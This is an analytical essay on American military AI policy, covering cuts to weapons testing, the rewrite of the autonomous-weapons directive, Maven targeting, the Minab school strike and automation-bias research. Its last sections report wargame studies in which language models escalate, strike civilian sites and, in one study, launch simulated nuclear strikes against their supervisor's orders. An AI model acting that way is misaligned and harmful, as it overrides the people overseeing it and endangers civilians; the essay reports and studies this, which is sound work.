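In May 2025 Hegseth cut about 74 percent of the staff and 80 percent of the budget of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone outside the services and their contractors would judge whether weapons work in combat conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of major programs. The services still run their own tests, but the office now has far fewer people to judge whether those tests are demanding enough.

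Hegseth justified the cut mainly as a way to remove duplicated work and save money, and said it would also help weapons reach the troops faster. A general campaign against bureaucracy explains the cut much better than military competition does. The office checks ships, aircraft and radios as well as AI, so a government worried about Chinese autonomous weapons would have had no reason to make cuts across the whole office, and might even have moved testers from other programs to AI.

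Its effect on autonomous weapons could still be large, because the Pentagon plans to buy many more of them. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts its 2027 budget request at roughly $54 billion. The 2027 request would also cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress may not grant either request, but if it grants both, a small office will have to judge a large number of new systems, many with software that is harder to test than Patriot's rules were.

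### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also requires companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Their contracts can no longer forbid, for example, using a model to choose targets without a person involved. No American law forbids autonomous weapons, so the remaining limits are the directive, commanders' orders and the general law of war.

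This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial language model the government authorized for use on classified networks. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, the company had also questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran.

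The administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", cancelled its federal contracts and began moving to other companies' models. Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits, both still in progress in June 2026. At that time, the National Security Agency was nevertheless using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's newer models.

Both sides had a serious argument. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does, and the Pentagon had just cut the office best placed to find them independently. But voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and an army can't rely on software whose seller may object in the middle of a war. Partly for this reason, CSIS argues that the government should own the software that directs drones.

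Rivalry with China does not explain the dispute well. If the government had mainly wanted to stay ahead of China, it would have had a strong reason to keep a capable model already running on its classified networks. Officials could reply that a supplier that can withdraw its product is a weakness an enemy might benefit from. But that would be a reason to want several suppliers, and the government could have found others without punishing this one.

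### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that.

The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI, and the White House wants a test range for national security uses if Congress pays for it. Contracts must prevent any company from disabling, degrading or materially changing a model that troops depend on, unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant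 exceptions of up to a year.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute. Horowitz agreed that the memorandum's passages about companies reflect the dispute, but otherwise saw more continuity than change. He said the Pentagon had already announced an update of the directive and that policy should change with the technology.

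Trump writes that competitors have fielded AI and autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and that his predecessors burdened American forces with procedure. This is as direct an appeal to competition as any in this series of changes. But the sentence ordering the rewrite gives different reasons, the rapid progress of AI and respect for the chain of command, and the memorandum names no foreign system that the old directive prevented America from matching. Rivalry probably made the order easier to justify, but the quarrel with a supplier and a revision already under way explain its timing better.

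The 90 days ended on September 3. Three months later, no new version appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether one exists or what it changes. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the rewrite without publishing it, as it did with its revised targeting manual in April. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, which could contain some of the rules.

Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Just Security recommends updating the definitions and keeping the framework. CSIS proposes classifying software that selects and engages targets as a weapon. This would subject more systems to review, although CSIS also wants America to move faster.

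If the new text becomes public, its exemptions and waiver will be more informative than its statement of principles. The Pentagon could leave the wording on human judgment unchanged and still let most autonomous weapons avoid the senior reviews by exempting one more category of "defence".

Weapons that shoot down drones are the clearest case of an outside threat speeding up approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the responsible task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected version of the guidance, which aims to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding these weapons. The enemy's drones are reason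 enough for haste, whether a pilot or a computer is flying them. Many of these weapons would also fall under the exemption for supervised defence against equipment, so the three senior officials may never see them.

### Congress and the defence bill

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He warned that autonomous weapons could hit friendly forces or civilians in countries that host American bases, and that those countries might then withdraw access. An enemy could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into such a mistake. He asked for answers by June 26 and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after the letter.

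The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on June 10. The draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require systems to let people intervene and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. Exercises before 2003 had repeatedly shown that Patriot was poor at recognizing friendly aircraft. A repository like this might have made that fault harder to ignore.

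Putting the review into law would make it harder to bypass. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive it, but neither can set aside a statute unless Congress writes in an exception. The draft's weakness is that it assigns checking tests to the same office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. It also does not precisely define "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the required controls give the phrase some meaning.

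The committee wants safeguards on autonomous weapons, but its draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Republicans accepted the text, which came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date in six months and has to take account of what adversaries are introducing. So the fear of rivals is also present in Congress, among people trying to make the safeguards permanent.

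The House committee's version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its own directive. POGO, a watchdog group that follows military spending, has since described the bill as "almost done", but it is not yet publicly clear which AI provisions will survive.

### Whether faster approval saves lives

Slow approval can lead to soldiers' deaths, as it did in Iraq during the years it took mine-resistant vehicles to arrive. Suppose a new anti-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, and full testing takes six months. Twelve soldiers would die during the delay, so the tests are justified only if they prevent more than 12 deaths, including civilian deaths. In peacetime, the same delay would cause no deaths. The argument for faster approval is therefore strong for a force that is losing people now to a threat the weapon would stop, and much weaker for one preparing for a war that may come in five years.

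An army can often issue the gun at once with an operator approving every shot, and hold back the automatic mode until the tests are finished. This works badly only where attacks come too fast for anyone to approve a shot, and the directive already exempts those cases.

The other argument for haste is that rivals don't wait. CSIS writes that Russia develops its V2U drone "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has". That appears to be true, but skipping safeguards helps Russia only if the resulting weapon is good, and little is known about how often the V2U hits the right targets. The paper is hardly an argument against testing, since CSIS also calls for systematic evaluation of how autonomous systems fail.

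Shanahan, who built the Pentagon's best-known AI program, says he is "all for speed" but calls speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Delivering untested tools early can also fail to save time, because troops refuse to use them or take longer to learn to trust them than the early delivery saved. Apache units left their Shadow drones at home, and a Navy captain put off an AI update while his ship was in combat.

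Horowitz is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first when they choose weapons. There is more reason to trust them to avoid faults that endanger the troops than faults that harm only civilians.

A reform's effect on safety depends largely on which delay it removes. Three senior officials may take months to find time for a meeting, and shortening that wait doesn't reduce safety. Ukraine's two-week approvals worked because pilots chose the targets and the systems were tested in combat. The cuts to the testing office, by contrast, remove the people who can tell whether the tests are sound, and the Pentagon hasn't shown that those people were a major cause of delay.

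### Britain's broader rules

Britain is a useful comparison because it fears Russia at least as much as the United States does. Its Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of force. In 2024 it issued JSP 936, a rulebook that covers all military uses of AI, including software that only advises, whereas the American directive covers only weapons. Under the British rules, the more serious the risk a project carries, the more senior the person who has to accept it.

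The promise is less firm than it looks because Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee criticized the lack of a definition in 2023, but the government declined to adopt one. Ministers can also change JSP 936, an internal document, as easily as Hegseth can change a directive.

Britain has faced competitive pressure too. Its defence review of June 2025 drew heavily on the war in Ukraine and called for a network linking sensors to weapons by 2027, but there is no public sign that Britain dismantled its testing to meet that deadline. If fear of a rival were enough to make a state cut its testers, we might expect Britain to have done so. One country is weak evidence, particularly one that buys many of its weapons from America and so relies partly on American tests. Still, the comparison suggests that domestic politics contributed more than competition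 to the American cuts.

### The talks in Geneva

National rules can't assure a state that its rivals will also follow rules, but an international agreement might. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave a group of government experts until 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

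The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. This gives the states that build autonomous weapons a veto over the rules for those weapons. The veto also gives these states a reason to keep taking part in the talks, and an agreement without them would do little to slow an arms race.

More than 120 states favour a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service attributes much of the growing pressure for regulation or a ban to ethical concerns. The most common proposal would ban those that nobody can use without breaking the law of war, for instance because their effects are unpredictable, and regulate the rest by limiting their targets, the area they search and how long they operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, also wants to ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

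Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and opposes new rules. India has also resisted a treaty. The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. In November 2025, it voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, after supporting a similar text the year before. The committee approved the resolution by 156 votes to five. The US reversal followed a change of president and was not obviously a response to any new Chinese or Russian weapon.

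China says it supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. To fall under its definition, a weapon must meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. Russia's V2U drone may meet the first condition, since recent ones carry no modem. Nothing suggests that it learns on its own in flight, so China's ban would probably not cover it.

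Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and write one without the objectors, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Most countries gave up landmines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw because they feared Russia. Landmines contain no software, but the withdrawals are one of the clearest recent cases of rivalry causing states to drop a safeguard.

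### What an inspector could see

A treaty would reassure rivals more if they could check that everyone obeys it. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images and measure a warhead's radiation at a storage site. But the forbidden part of an autonomous weapon may be a software setting that a technician can change after the inspectors leave.

If a state did let inspectors read its software, they could confirm that a particular drone runs an approved version by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the program. But they would have to trust that the state had shown them all its drones and wouldn't change their software later. They also couldn't tell from the fingerprint what a recognition program has learned to attack. To find out, they would have to run thousands of images through it. They would then also learn which decoys fool it, and no army would willingly give a rival that information.

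Evidence is easier to get after an attack. The target-selection records called for in the Senate's draft would show whether a person chose a target, but the state under suspicion would hold them and decide whether to release them. Whoever finds wreckage can examine it without that state's permission. Ukraine learned more about Russia's V2U drone from crashed examples than it could have from any Russian declaration.

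This favours rules about hardware that survives a crash. A treaty could require every weapon that selects its own targets to carry a radio that lets a person call it off. An investigator could quickly check a wreck for the radio, but wouldn't learn whether anyone had been monitoring the weapon, and heavy jamming might have blocked an order to stop.

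## Human approval when AI proposes thousands of targets

People can approve targets that software proposes without really checking them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, said that people would always decide what to shoot and when, RTÉ reported. He also said AI can do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. People haven't become faster at checking targets, so a headquarters whose software proposes them faster has to find more reviewers, leave some proposals unused or spend less time on each one.

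### From sensor data to a proposed target

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, after its drones had for years recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software that grew out of the project. The software, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir, puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

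Image-recognition models search this material and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts are responsible for confirming or correcting the labels. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

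Palantir later added a large language model, Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has since fallen out with the Pentagon over its contract. Users can ask Claude questions in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Maven can also draft summaries of intelligence reports. An officer who reads a fluent one-page summary about a building may never open the reports behind it, and so may not notice that the newest one is ten years old.

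According to the best-known figures, which Steckler attributes to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS attributes the same tenfold and fivefold gains to an unnamed agency official quoted in Katrina Manson's book on Maven, so both sets of figures probably come from one person. The agency produced Maven's image-recognition models, so its officials have a reason to think well of them.

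The 5,000 figure is a processing capacity, and the United States struck far fewer targets a day. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to CSIS estimates reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Even the first day's total was only about a fifth of the claimed daily capacity.

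### Ten minutes or twenty seconds

If Maven did propose 5,000 targets in a day and each got a ten-minute review from one person, the reviews would take about 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, they would take about 28 hours, which four people could manage. The table repeats the calculation for the number of targets actually struck and for a two-hour review.

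| Targets a day | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each | 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average struck in Iran) | 1.9 hours, 1 person | 57 hours, 7 people | 684 hours, 86 people |
| 1,000 (roughly the first day) | 5.6 hours, 1 person | 167 hours, 21 people | 2,000 hours, 250 people |
| 5,000 (reported capacity) | 28 hours, 4 people | 833 hours, 104 people | 10,000 hours, 1,250 people |

A 20-person team using Maven matched the 2,000-strong targeting cell of 2003. If that team had to review 5,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift and divided them evenly, each member would have less than two minutes per proposal, even if they did nothing else.

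The pace in Iran didn't require such hasty review. Seven people could have given 342 targets ten minutes each, so the number of strikes doesn't by itself prove that anyone rubber-stamped them. But reviewers may also have had to read many proposals that never became strikes, and while ten minutes is enough to look at a picture of a building, it is probably not enough to find out whether the building's use has changed since it was put on a list. Reviewing every target on the first day for two hours would have taken 250 people, but the United States once had eight times as many in a single targeting cell. It also chose the day the war began, so it could have checked buildings over the preceding weeks.

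The Pentagon has said a good deal about how much its staff used Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that users' peak daily consumption of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign. This figure measures activity, but to judge whether approval was more than nominal, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they refused. For example, if 5 percent of proposals are wrong and reviewers refuse one in a thousand, they approve most of the wrong ones.

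### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards base. The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported more than 100 dead children and called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

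The investigators who found the United States responsible also concluded, in preliminary findings that became public on March 11, that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. An independent inquiry sent its findings to Central Command in April. Egypt Independent reported that an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon still had not published the results, and Common Dreams reported that senators were demanding a plan to prevent a repeat.

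Former officials told Semafor's Reed Albergotti that people were to blame for a deadly strike on a school in Iran, after critics had quickly blamed Claude (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They pointed to old data that people had compiled and the Pentagon then fed into Maven. This is plausible, since armed forces made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because targeting databases still showed the embassy at its old address.

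There is still no public answer to what Maven did with the bad data, a question that lawyers at the Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre, raised during the investigation. The software could have ranked the school high on the list, matched it with a missile, or only displayed a target that planners had already picked. Anthropic may not know. Its chief executive said in an interview that he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA.

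Two later accounts of why the error went uncorrected suggest different remedies. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed years before the strike that the site had changed, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems weren't connected. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, a New Arab article citing CNN, says the software for developing targets contained repeated alerts that the intelligence was old and needed checking. Three sources told CNN that people ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency".

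Both accounts could be right, if the alerts gave only the age of the data and the note explained what had changed. Connecting the databases would fix the first problem but would not help with the second, because a planner who clicks past one warning can click past another. If CNN's sources are right, the failure at Minab was very close to nominal approval, because the people preparing the strike went ahead even though they had access to information that should have stopped or at least delayed it.

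The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on this kind of harm. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and officials said those nine were not allowed to investigate Minab. Nobody has shown that a full staff would have caught the error. The cuts came before the war, so the need to keep up with Iran can't have caused them.

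### What Congress heard in September

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions involving AI. Oliverio (2026) reported on the hearing for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists no witness from the Pentagon. The commission can hold hearings but can't write laws.

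The Carnegie witness, Steven Feldstein, had earlier told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the new feature of AI targeting in Iran was its scale. Human Rights Watch (2026) had proposed a remedy in June, a moratorium that would last until, among other things, the speed and scale of military AI are within the "cognitive capacities of users".

That phrase could become a usable rule. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each target can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. A force could set that as a limit, and an auditor could check it against the system's logs. But a reviewer could stay within the limit without paying attention to the targets. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Oyer and O’Shaughnessy (2026), has a similar worry about the Senate's plan to write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law. He said that without ways to hold people accountable,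 it might succeed only in "preserving the appearance of human control".

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an Israeli system called Lavender that rated many of Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army authorized wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. By their account, officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

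If these figures are right, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and the check could catch only the women among them. The 20-second check was short, and it also had little to do with the most likely error, which was confusing another man with a militant. Spending a full minute on the same check would have helped no more.

A better review was feasible. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers could complete in 39 eight-hour shifts each, much less time than the war lasted.

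The Israeli military disputes nearly all of this. It acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. It said its systems help analysts rather than replace them, and it called the published figures "baseless in fact". Outsiders can't determine which figures are right. Calling Lavender a database doesn't answer the main charge, because an officer can approve a database entry as carelessly as an algorithm's recommendation. The writer in The Cove concludes that the Israeli military's procedure was either inadequate for the pace, or adequate but too poorly documented to withstand independent review.

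### Experiments on trusting a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite conflicting evidence, or to miss something because the machine didn't flag it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The instruments showed both groups the correct information, but when the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid.

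Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people in conditions closer to those of a targeting cell. Volunteers saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which kind one of them was and decide whether to fire a drone's missile at it. A robot then gave randomly generated advice, which the researchers had warned could be wrong. When the robot disagreed, volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

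The broadest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly military aircraft from enemy aircraft, then identified the aircraft in a picture and could change their answer. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before deciding whether to change it, and Horowitz and Kahn varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. They also measured participants' knowledge of AI and experience using it.

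People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. Task difficulty and the adviser's supposed competence also influenced how people responded.

This is a problem for a force that is adopting AI quickly. Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. If so, about half of the users at any time have used it for less than six months, and many of them probably know just enough to trust it too much. A short introductory course could make this worse by turning sceptics into overconfident beginners.

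Still, these experiments are a limited guide to war. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public, nobody could die, and changing an answer on the advice of a well-tested system is often sensible. Professional experience might make officers more careful, though it didn't for the Patriot crews in 2003. None of the three experiments tested people under pressure from a commander to approve a thousand targets overnight.

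### Whether a rival set the pace

Hamas and Iran were both weaker than the militaries they fought. Hamas had no air force and no targeting software comparable to Israel's. Iran had missiles and drones, but it would not have overtaken the United States in AI if American planners had spent another hour checking a building. Competition in AI explains almost nothing about the pace of either campaign, because the pace would have been much the same against an enemy with no AI.

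Speed can matter even against a weaker enemy. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes of firing, and Iran could hit American bases while its launchers survived. This is a reason to act quickly against launchers, but a building such as a school doesn't move, so a force could review buildings in a separate, slower queue than moving targets.

The pace doesn't match the strength of the enemy either. Israel said it had struck 11,000 targets in Gaza after 23 days, an average of 478 a day according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The American average against Iran, a much stronger opponent, was 342. But in the first four days of the Iran war, the United States and Israel together hit more than twice as many targets a day as Israel had in Gaza. These comparisons are rough because armies may count targets differently. Abraham's sources attributed the pace in Gaza to superiors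 who kept pressing them for more targets.

The American air campaign in Vietnam showed that heavy bombing doesn't require AI. Software lets a small staff prepare more targets, and once a headquarters can prepare a thousand a day, it is easy to treat the number as an achievement. Steckler finds that faster and larger strikes on Iran have not led to strategic success. If speed had been a response to some danger from Iran, officials would probably have described what it prevented, but they have mostly described how much the software processed.

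Competition with stronger states probably helped put Maven in American headquarters. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes Hegseth telling senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead". In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, justified making Maven a permanent programme by the need to keep a "decision advantage". Palantir's chief executive speaks of a world of haves and have-nots, a view that also helps the company sell software. But Maven began as a way to get through drone video from wars against insurgents. Speaking about the Iran campaign in May, Stanley said "my biggest fear is really not the adversary at this point", because he was more worried about having enough computing power for his own users.

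Rivalry could matter more in the next war. The Cove describes a hypothetical Pacific war in which an Australian officer has 90 seconds to authorize a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and his lawyer has 30 seconds to advise him. A war with China might impose such deadlines. The staff would then bring the habits they had formed in Iran, where they could have checked fixed targets for longer with little military disadvantage.

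### Whether the same software could make targeting more careful

Stanley argues that people and machines both make mistakes, but that a good team of the two, checking each other, would make far fewer. This argument has some merit. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said that before this software, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, which leaves about 14 minutes for analysis in an eight-hour shift. If software took over the gathering, the same analyst could spend most of the day checking whether a target is what the file describes.

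People also make serious mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching, so he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat, where interpreting what a soldier sees requires context that the software lacks.

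As his example shows, AI would help most by looking for reasons not to strike. That would do some of the reviewers' work for them, whereas proposing targets adds to it. The software could compare a ten-year-old label with last month's satellite image and detect a painted playground. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. This could be true of a headquarters that spent the saved time on such checks, but it is hard to reconcile with reports that planners ignored alerts at Minab.

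The response to a warning therefore matters as much as the warning. The Cove proposes that units flag AI recommendations based on doubtful data, but says the flag "does not stop the strike". It only changes the paperwork and triggers a later review. The Minab case suggests that this is too weak, at least for buildings. A stricter rule would block the strike until a second person had looked at recent evidence and signed for the target. The Cove does suggest a second authority for riskier strikes. It also suggests asking the legal officer whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds independently of the AI.

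An armed force could also test how well its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans and record how many the screeners catch. A targeting cell could do the same in exercises by planting known schools and clinics among the proposed targets and varying the pace. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors when they review 40 targets a shift, but only 30 when they review 400, the commander can justify limiting how many targets to send them.

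## Command and nuclear decisions

A commander and his staff settle larger questions than a targeting cell, which reviews one building or vehicle at a time. They decide whether to attack this week or wait, which brigade goes first, and whether to answer the loss of an aircraft with a protest, a strike on the battery that shot it down, or strikes on the enemy's capital. AI can advise on such decisions by drafting plans and predicting the enemy's response. It can also have authority, so that units carry out its orders unless a person intervenes. The use of AI for advice is spreading quickly, but there is no good public evidence that any state has given AI authority over a whole operation.

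### Why errors in command show late

Command decisions produce much less feedback than drone flights. Ukraine's units fly thousands of drones a day, so it can judge a new drone module within days. A state may face a serious crisis only once every few years, and no two are alike. A bad plan can also succeed because the enemy's was worse, and nobody can see how the rejected plan would have turned out.

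Suppose an advisory program would recommend a disastrous escalation in one crisis out of 20, and a state has a crisis every two years. The state would have a slightly better than even chance of going 26 years without seeing that recommendation. By then its officers would trust the program, and engineers would have replaced the underlying model many times. Exercises can supply more cases, but they test a plan only against somebody's guess about how the enemy behaves.

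### What Washington and Beijing are building

The best-documented American project is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge as using large language models to draft operations plans and orders, and simulations to play the plans out. People are supposed to oversee it. It went first to the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which would fight any war with China or Russia, so rivalry probably influenced where the Pentagon began.

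AI does seem to speed up planning. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook, says that teams in an independent test finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The summary doesn't name who ran the test, and Scale AI sells the software.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project for battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, 2026). An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching reports, running a simulation and revising a plan. The same month, Tucker reported continuing concern about who governs such agents (*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026)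 argues that agents built on language models suit battle management better than older software, and that companies are already building, testing or selling them.

These tools officially only advise commanders, but an agent that decides which reports to fetch and which simulations to run narrows the options before a commander sees them. A commander who receives three plans still has full authority to choose among them, but is unlikely to think of a fourth.

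Much less is public about China. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists one Chinese command system, the People's Liberation Army's ChatBIT, and classes it as demonstrated, but Maven as deployed. The list relies on public information up to 2024, so the army may since have advanced ChatBIT or dropped it.

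Chinese military writers have thought about machines in command. In the 2010s, Chen Hanghui predicted a battlefield "singularity", when people can no longer keep up with the pace of machine-driven combat. American officers have worried about the same thing. But an essay in a military journal is weak evidence of what an army will let software decide, and no public evidence shows that a Chinese unit takes orders from AI.

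### The first crisis games

Researchers test how language models behave in crises by having them play out invented ones. In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models act as the leaders of eight imaginary countries. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear attacks were rare. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

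Those models are long obsolete, but the problem persists in newer ones. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning were not reliably safer.

Drinkall adapted Rivera's method to study targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, split between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each game, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military bases, sites with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations, and plainly civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

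Llama attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes a game and Gemini 0.90. Models also chose sites where strikes endangered more civilians as the games went on, with expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to how often a model hit civilians.

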